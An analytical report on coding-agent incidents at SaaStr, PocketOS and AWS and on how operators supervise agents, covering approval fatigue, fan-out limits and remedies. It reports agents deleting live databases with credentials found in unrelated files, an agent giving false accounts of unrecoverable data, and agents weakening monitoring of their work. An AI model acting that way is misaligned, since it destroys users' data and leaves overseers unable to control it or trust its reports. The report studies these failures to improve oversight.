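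The agent got empty results when it queried the database. It then ran the command "npm run db:push", according to a message quoted in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. In many projects, a command with this name changes the database's tables to match the program's code. Programmers run it routinely, and its name doesn't include a word for deletion. A list of forbidden delete commands, like the one that limits Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, could easily omit it.

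The agent's own account of the accident is poor evidence. It wrote to Lemkin that it had destroyed "months of work" (Fortune, 2025), but he had been using Replit for about nine days. It also wrote that a rollback couldn't restore the data, although Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, said that a rollback included database changes. The agent had no access to that documentation, according to SaaStr. A model can generate a confident answer about a backup without having checked for one, so an operator should check the backup system directly.

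Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive had announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as still in beta then. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads its contents from a copy.

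The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it removes a table from the development database, publishing the app removes the table from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could lose data and waits for the user to approve them. This is an improvement, but Replit's customers include people who can't program, and some of them may approve a change without understanding the warning.

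Users can also undo the separation between development and production databases. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying" while an app is changing quickly. Another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate SaaStr's arrangement.

### PocketOS and its hosting company

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company, on a volume, which is a virtual disk. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main account of the accident is by Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

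- 24 April 2026, afternoon: The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it met a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume. It searched for a token that would let it do so, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command to Railway. Nine seconds later the live database and its backups were gone.
- Within ten minutes: Crane contacted Railway's chief executive on the social network X.
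- 25 April: People arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.
- By 30 April: Crane and Railway both said the data was back, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

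Accounts differ on how the agent got its access. Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the live system. In both first-hand accounts, the agent found a token on the user's own machine. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token was account-wide, the most powerful kind Railway issues. So Crane never meant the agent to have this credential, but the agent could read the file that held it.

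Crane and Railway still disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, each limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. Even the narrower tokens might not have helped, because they don't restrict what their holder can do within those limits. If Crane needed to change the live system's web addresses, he needed a token that worked in production, and that token could presumably have deleted the production volume too. The job called for a credential that covered only web addresses.

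Railway already guarded against accidental deletion by keeping deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but only if they were deleted in its dashboard, the website where people manage their systems. The agent used the API, the interface for programs, where deletion was immediate. Railway knew of this difference. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window didn't apply.

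After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the delay to the API and the backups. It also disclosed that it keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and that the agent's command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. Much of the harm that weekend therefore came from not knowing what had survived. Lemkin had also not known what survived after Replit's agent told him that his data could not be recovered.

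### Amazon's Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes to a system at AWS in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. No account mentions permanent data loss.

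In its reply, Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access rights, and wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests approval before every action by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

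A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the Kiro agent resolve problems without human intervention, according to GeekWire. If they had turned off Kiro's requests for approval, its autonomy was part of the cause, but if someone approved the deletion, the approval check failed. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has published enough to show which happened. They also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper said happened at AWS and Amazon says happened in another part of the company.

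Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The timing of the review also matters, because a colleague who approves access before work begins may do so before the agent has proposed deleting anything.

Amazon's approval rules came up again in March 2026, after four serious incidents on its retail website in one week. One of them left shoppers unable to pay for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but that the reference was removed before staff met to discuss them. A senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

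Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a temporary return to more human and procedural checks. In the same article, Amazon objected that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. Both accounts could be right if the extra checks apply to all changes to critical systems, whether or not AI was used.

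In the one retail incident that involved AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The agent only gave advice, which is level 0 on the US Department of War's scale. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no better information than the agent.

### Which single limit would have been enough

The table considers each limit on its own, and whether it would have prevented the harm.

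| Limit | SaaStr | PocketOS | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Yes, the agent would have damaged only test data | No, they existed, but the token worked in both | Probably not, if the job was on the live system |
| Narrower credential | Yes, if it could only read live data | Yes, if it covered only web addresses | Yes, if it couldn't delete the environment |
| Delay on deletion | Uncertain, because the system may not have treated the command as a deletion | Nearly, because Crane could have undone it within minutes | It might have shortened the outage |
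| Backups out of reach | No, but a backup made recovery possible | No, but surviving copies made recovery possible | No, because the harm was the outage itself |
| Second person's approval | Yes, if Replit had enforced it | Yes, if the request had identified the live database | Yes, if the reviewer had seen the plan to delete |

For SaaStr, separate databases were the best choice because they work even if the agent ignores every instruction and the operator isn't watching. PocketOS had separate environments, but they didn't help because one token gave access to both. A narrower credential would have stopped the agent, but only if Crane had known to create one. The delay seems more dependable there because it applies to every token, including one forgotten in a file.

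A delay has limits. Someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, so a volume deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday is lost if nobody notices by 6 p.m. on Sunday. The delay also doesn't protect against other changes, such as an agent setting every price in the online shop to zero. It can be inconvenient too. In August 2026 a Railway customer tried several ways of deleting an unwanted volume and thought that all of them had failed. The reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) was that the volume was already in its 48-hour window, which even Railway's staff could not shorten. That restriction is useful when an agent is trying to rush a deletion.

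The command that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers beginning "3d2c42fb", so a tired engineer asked to approve it might well have done so. A useful approval request would show the volume's name, that it held live data, and when a customer last used it. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. If confirming only means entering the volume's name in the same interface, an agent can look the name up.

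Backups didn't prevent any of these accidents, but they determined how much damage two of them did. In 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted an Australian fund's systems and data, though nobody has attributed the accident to an AI agent. Google's copies in other regions didn't stop the deletion. The fund, which managed $124 billion, would have lost everything it stored there if another company hadn't held a backup, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

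### Whether a person would have done the same

Everyone in these disputes has an interest in who is blamed. Amazon sells Kiro and blames the engineer's permissions. Crane, whose customers lost their bookings, blames Cursor and Railway. Railway partly blames its old API, but Abdelwahab also argues that agents behave differently from people. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user replied that anyone who doesn't leave a production key in a random file should be fine.

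Amazon is plainly right that the same thing could have happened by hand. A role that lets an agent delete an environment lets an engineer delete it too, and the Australian fund's case shows that large accidental deletions can happen without an AI agent. But this doesn't establish that a person would have deleted the environment, or would have made such mistakes as often.

The PocketOS case suggests that a person's mistake was more likely to be reversible than an agent's, even with the same access, because people and agents tend to use different routes to the same system. An engineer who met a mismatched credential in a test environment could have searched unrelated files for a more powerful key and used it to delete a volume, but most would probably have asked a colleague which credential to use. One who decided to delete the volume would probably have used the dashboard, where the 48-hour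 delay applied.

The SaaStr case is more mixed. Testing and live use shared a database, so anyone working on the app could have damaged live data by accident. But a hired programmer with eleven written warnings would be much less likely to keep changing things during a freeze. It is unclear whether an engineer would have acted as Kiro did, because too little is known about the fault it was trying to fix. Deleting and recreating an environment is a normal repair for a test system, and an engineer who mistook a live system for a test one might also have chosen it.

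Abdelwahab's general explanation for such differences is that agents work faster and take more steps than people, can drift in how they interpret a task, and often don't know how much depends on what they are about to delete. A person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue. This explanation fits the accidents, but Abdelwahab offers no measurements, and companies rarely publish cases in which an agent stopped and asked. A fair test would give engineers and agents the same faults and the same credentials in a copy of a real system, then count the destructive actions each group takes.

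Agents that make destructive mistakes at the same rate per task as people can still cause more accidents, because they complete more tasks. Suppose both make such a mistake once in 10,000 tasks. An engineer who completes 1,000 tasks a year would make one about every ten years, while twenty agents that each complete 50 tasks a day would make one about every ten days. Access rules that were good enough for the engineer may therefore be too loose for the agents, even if Amazon is right that the tool makes no difference to the risk of any single task.

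Each accident happened because an agent made a bad choice and had the access to carry it out, so the access arrangement was only part of the cause. It is still better to fix the access arrangement first, because a company can change permissions immediately but can't be sure what a model will do. Crane, who is on the other side of the dispute, reaches a similar view, writing that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

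His evidence supports this more strongly than he notices. After the deletion, the agent quoted the safety rule it had broken, which forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a disk at a hosting company isn't a Git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover it. The agent's instructions also prohibited guessing, but that rule is too vague for any program to enforce. A written list of prohibitions will usually omit something, but a credential that covers only web addresses blocks every other action, including those nobody thought to prohibit.

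### Misjudging the edge of a workspace

In September 2026 an agent deleted 48,000 files after it misjudged where its workspace ended. The PocketOS agent seems to have made a related mistake. It told Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. That explanation may be no more reliable than those Replit's agent gave, but it fits the PocketOS agent's task.

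Such mistakes are easy to make because an agent often can't see where its workspace ends. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to clear out a folder of temporary files. The folder contains a link, created for an earlier test, to the folder of customers' invoices. A program that follows links treats the invoices as part of the temporary folder. The agent can therefore delete them while following its instructions and working only in the folder it was given.

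More careful wording won't reliably solve this, because the agent isn't disobeying. The shop could instead run the agent in a sandbox that leaves out the invoices or makes them read-only. The operating system then enforces the workspace boundary, and the agent gets an error message if it guesses the boundary wrong. Keeping deleted files in a holding folder for a few days would let the shop recover them, as Railway's delay does, provided the agent can't empty the folder.

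Agents can misjudge what they are permitted to do, as well as which environment they are working in. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. Delays, backups and logs are useful limits only if the agent can't use its credentials to change them.

### What a team would add

All of these accidents involved a single agent, and a team would change the risks in several ways. The simplest is that more agents have more chances to find a forgotten key. If each agent on a machine has a 1% chance of finding and misusing such a key in a given month, the chance that at least one of twenty agents will do so is about 18%, even if the agents don't influence each other.

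A deletion can also affect agents that had nothing to do with it. Suppose one worker deletes the online shop's order database at night. A second worker's tests fail because the tables are missing, so it creates new, empty ones. The tests pass, and the nightly backup saves the empty database. If the shop keeps only its latest few backups, a few such nights will replace every good copy and make a recoverable loss permanent, even though every agent after the first acted reasonably. An operator who discovers a deletion should therefore stop the whole team before attempting repairs.

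Reviewer agents would have been little help at PocketOS, because code review covers changes an agent proposes to merge, and the agent there sent its command straight to the hosting company. In a team, it would also be harder to find out which agent sent such a command. If several agents share one token, the host's log shows the same user for all of them. This is a practical reason to follow IMDA's advice and give every agent its own identity.

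A team could also prevent this kind of accident by giving agents a way to escalate problems. The PocketOS agent lacked a working credential, which is a good reason to stop and escalate. Gas Town's escalation path is meant for such cases, but the worker has to treat itself as blocked. The PocketOS agent instead found a way around the obstacle, and an agent that can reach a powerful key may never have a reason to ask for help.

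## How operators supervise agents in practice

The operator of the PocketOS agent learned of the problem only from the damage. How soon operators learn of a problem depends partly on how often agents ask for input and partly on how closely people watch the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on both for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

### What Anthropic measured

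The study uses two sets of records. The first is from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and some measures use half a million of them. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. This sample covers thousands of customers but shows each action without the rest of its session. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude judge how complex each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved. They checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

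A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 this threshold had risen above 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

When these figures were collected, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

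The agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for missing credentials or access in 12%. These averages can't predict what an agent will do in a given case; the PocketOS agent, for example, didn't ask, though it also ran on a Claude model.

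Only 0.8% of the customers' tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. Claude had to judge from limited context whether each call was reversible, and the same action can be reversible or permanent depending on how it is done, as with deleting a volume at Railway.

### Better supervision or less of it

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder emphasized that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. The rise in interruptions, from one turn in 20 to one in 11, is consistent with both descriptions.

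Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares are the same for new and experienced users, new users interrupt to supply context or a correction in 1.6% of turns, and experienced users do so in 2.9%. Experienced users might also interrupt in cases where new users would refuse a permission request, in which case they don't stop the agent more often overall.

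The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users may have supervised differently from the beginning, and they may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

Above all, the data can't show the faults that nobody noticed. Anthropic reports that between August and December, its own staff's interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That is encouraging, but Claude judged the success, and the improvement doesn't show whether people got better at spotting failures. Among customers' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. These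 figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But customers may review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

Researchers can study the faults people miss by planting faults in code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them but contained a hidden fault in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

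Skill in Python helped people fix the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so the number of Claude Code sessions someone has had may be a poor guide to how well they supervise it. Anthropic's data clearly shows that experienced users supervise differently, but it gives little evidence that they supervise better.

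### When people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Users can change which actions need a prompt, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that they became less careful.

A reviewer who approves nearly every command may still be careful. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

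The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so asking a person to approve whatever the automatic check had let through would have added very little.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that after a lot of clicking, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The test supports this, as testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who saw many prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with.

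The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. An operator might check a command more carefully if it were aimed at a live database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and wants people to leave it running for longer. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain all of it.

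Caution may wear off quickly even without a stream of prompts. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The numbers are small, and the overall rate was almost the same before and after a visible failure, so this is only weak evidence of how long caution lasts.

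On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. New users in the February study began by approving each action and gradually stopped, but people who start now may never approve actions one by one. Nobody has yet shown whether these users learn when to interrupt. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

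### Ten steps or fifty agents

Companies vary widely in how long they let agents run before a human intervenes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a survey of agent developers from July to October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Of 60 agents in use or on trial, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

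A year later, Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's Kiro, said one engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). Kam's figure is a maximum and comes from the product's maker. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at a time.

The two figures differ partly because they date from different times and cover different kinds of work. The survey covered 26 fields, including banking and healthcare, where an agent may have no quick way to check its own answer. A coding agent can compile its program, run the tests and correct its mistakes before it returns to a person. One figure also measures how long an agent runs, while the other measures how many run together, two quantities that research on robots connects.

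### How many agents one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use it to set an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to put it back on course:

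fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a coding agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs a two-minute check, its operator can check ten other agents in that time, and so supervise 11 in total. To supervise 50, the operator needs time to check the other 49 while each agent works, so each agent has to run unattended for 98 minutes.

| Time unattended | Time per check | Agents per person |
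|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds (median Claude Code turn) | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 |
| 45 minutes (exceeded by one turn in 1,000 in January 2026) | 2 minutes | 23 |
| 98 minutes | 2 minutes | 50 |
| 20 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 2 |
| 8 hours 49 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 50 |

The 10.8 minutes in the last two rows is the average time participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues spent on a task when they fixed its hidden fault. When they missed the fault, they spent 5.8 minutes. These times include instructing the agent and repairing the fault, so they overstate how long a check takes. But they suggest that two minutes is often too short to find a fault the tests don't reveal. An operator can always reach 50 agents by checking less carefully, which would count as an improvement under the formula.

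It also assumes that the operator never rests. With 11 agents and two-minute checks, the checks fill all 22 minutes of each cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the operator could supervise seven agents. For the operator to supervise 50, each agent would have to run for about 141 minutes between checks.

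If three agents stop at the same moment, two of them have to wait for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time, so an average wait of two minutes reduces the number of agents one person can supervise from 11 to six. They tested this in a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including waiting time lowered estimates of how many drones a person could manage by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't notice when a drone needed attention. Even when the operator only had to handle exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%.

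Waiting for a review usually only delays a coding agent's work, whereas a drone that has to wait may miss its target. The delay does less harm when the agent is writing new features than when it is repairing a shop's checkout. Operators can use Gas Town's problems view to shorten the wait for agents that have stopped.

Switching between agents takes time too. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator works out what it has been doing. If the operator needs one minute for this before each two-minute check, the limit falls from 11 agents to seven. Olsen and Goodrich add that the effort per robot rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember the state of each one. The programmer Kent Beck had this trouble with a group of coding agents and found himself tracking details that he thought the system should have tracked.

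An agent can work for 98 minutes only if someone has given it a clear task, so the formula should also include the time spent specifying that task. If each task takes 15 minutes to specify and two minutes to check, each of 50 agents would have to run unattended for nearly 14 hours. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), a talk by an AWS engineer who works on Kiro, describes a ten-day sprint in which six engineers at Prime Video worked with agents. Before it began, a senior engineer spent three weeks dividing the work into small, detailed tasks. At five days a week, that is 15 days of preparation for 60 days of engineers' work, or one day for every four.

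Robot researchers disagree about how far to trust the limit. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested people and found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots a person manages. They attribute this to operators misjudging how long a robot can safely be left. However, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation and found that the largest workable team is always at least as big as the usual estimate, and that the order in which the person attends to the robots matters. Good scheduling may well help, but for coding agents, hidden faults and preparation seem more likely to set the limit.

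### The hardest work with the least practice

An operator with enough time may still lack the skill to intervene. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person must watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

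Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching the machine may no longer be skilled at running it. But when the machine fails, something unusual is probably happening, and the operator needs more skill than before. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this. Watching is also hard, and even a highly motivated person can't keep looking for rare events for more than about half an hour.

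Software operators face similar conditions. At AWS, engineers who work the way Liguori describes write perhaps 1% or 2% of their code by hand. A later study by Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If the shop's checkout fails and no agent can repair it, the person who takes over may not have written payment code for a year and may never have read this code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that new programmers may never develop the knowledge they need to intervene, and cites studies that link sustained use of AI to lost skills and weaker vigilance.

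Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Software often meets this condition better than many of the plants she discusses, because a team can often roll back a release within minutes and look for the cause afterwards. An aircraft in flight can't stop this way, and a rollback won't restore a shop's lost orders. Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a machine that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control it. An agent that makes a failing test pass without repairing the cause hides the fault in much the same way.

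She recommends that operators practice at the controls during each shift or, failing that, on a simulator. A software team could have its engineers repair some faults by hand, or rehearse an outage on a copy of the system. This takes time away from work that agents could do faster, but without it, naming a responsible human achieves little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an older survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. The survey concluded that people largely can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies can give a false sense of security. The same worry applies to the Department of War's rule that whoever approves an agent's work answers for it.

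### Remedies and the evidence for them

Much supervision now happens before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers also used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee of correct code, which misses hidden faults like those Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

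**Sorting by reversibility.** Kam's team uses an old Amazon distinction between decisions that are easy to undo (two-way doors) and those that are hard to undo (one-way doors). According to Doerrfeld, the team freely adds optional extensions to Kiro but is more careful about how the product handles memory, because users come to rely on it. The distinction also applies to single actions. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) cites an earlier recommendation that agents need human approval for consequential or irreversible actions. If the shop's agents take 1,000 actions a day and Anthropic's 0.8% figure applies, the operator would see eight approval requests a day instead of 1,000.

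Eight requests are few enough to read properly, which should reduce approval fatigue, though neither Doerrfeld's article nor Anthropic's studies test this. The danger is that a system will sort a harmful command into the other 992, as it might easily have done with the routine command that destroyed SaaStr's data. Auto mode does this kind of sorting, and its 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands is the best available measure of how often the sorting fails.

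Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People evidently read the plans, perhaps because plans describe what they want done, while a prompt asks about a command they may not understand. A rejection may only mean that the user had a better idea, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes reviewing plans prevents.

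For complex, ambiguous work, Amazon engineers agree on a written specification with the agent before it writes code. In a trial with 50 ordinary Amazon teams, half sped up their delivery of changes by less than three times, while the other half had a median speedup of 4.5 times. Liguori attributes the difference to new working habits, including written specifications and tests that agents can run on their own. But the teams adopted several habits together, and the trial didn't measure faults. A good plan also can't reveal mistakes in the code written from it.

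**Batching questions.** An agent can save its minor questions and ask them together. If the operator needs one minute to recall the task and one minute for each answer, five separate questions take ten minutes and a batch of five takes six. The evidence for batching is indirect. The Amazon teams that Liguori describes tell agents to keep correcting their work until it meets a stated standard before returning to a person. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, two-thirds of agents could take minutes or longer to respond, so a delay is often acceptable. But an agent may guess an answer and build on it for an hour before anyone corrects it, so questions that affect the rest of the task shouldn't wait.

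Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model score its confidence in each result. Experts then check the results with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample is important because a model can give a wrong result a high score. Pan and colleagues describe this practice but don't measure how many faults it finds.

Suppose the shop's agents finish 100 changes in a week and five contain hidden faults. A reviewer who reads ten changes at random and catches every fault in them has a 42% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer catches 39% of hidden faults, as participants in the experiment did, the chance falls to about 18%. Sampling can therefore help estimate the quality of the work over time, but it is a poor way to stop a particular fault. It also lets a reviewer spend ten minutes on one change instead of two minutes on each of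 five.

Doerrfeld's article recommends counting rollbacks and repeated instructions, because people can inflate line and pull request counts. It gives no figures on whether this improves the work. Rollbacks happen only when someone notices a fault, so a team that stops looking for faults may appear to improve. Teams should compare rollbacks with the number of changes and also count faults that customers report.

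Reviewers can also learn from rollbacks what they missed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before doing three more. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 in the last three. Everyone saw their results, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Participants' confidence barely changed, so learning that they had missed a fault may have made them check more carefully without making them better at judging when they had checked enough.

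### A day with ten agents

The events and numbers in this example day are invented. The operator works for the online shop from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., with an hour for lunch.

- **9:00.** The operator reads ten plans, at six minutes each, and sends four back. One plan doesn't say whether customers may combine two discount codes, so the operator decides that they may not.
- **10:00.** The agents start work. Each will stop about four times during the day, for a five-minute check. They save minor questions for these stops, but ask at once about anything irreversible.
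- **11:40.** An agent asks to delete 2,000 unused customer accounts. The request doesn't mention a backup, so the operator refuses and asks for one first.
- **12:30.** During lunch, two agents finish and wait. Neither is working on the live system, so this costs only time.
- **2:00.** The operator spends 11 minutes on each of five finished changes, two that affect payments and three chosen at random. One of the three passes its tests but refunds customers the price before the discount. It goes back to the agent.
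- **4:40.** Customers report wrong delivery charges. The operator rolls back the latest release in five minutes, then needs another 15 to find the cause in code that an agent wrote. The operator had approved that change after a five-minute check.
- **5:50.** The operator records the rollback beside the change and decides to write the repair by hand tomorrow, for practice. Changes to delivery charges will get a close review from now on.

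The plans took 60 minutes, the 40 short checks took 200, the close reviews took 55 and the rollback took 20. The total was 335 minutes, or 70% of an eight-hour day. An eleventh agent would add 26 minutes for its plan and checks, bringing the total to 75%.
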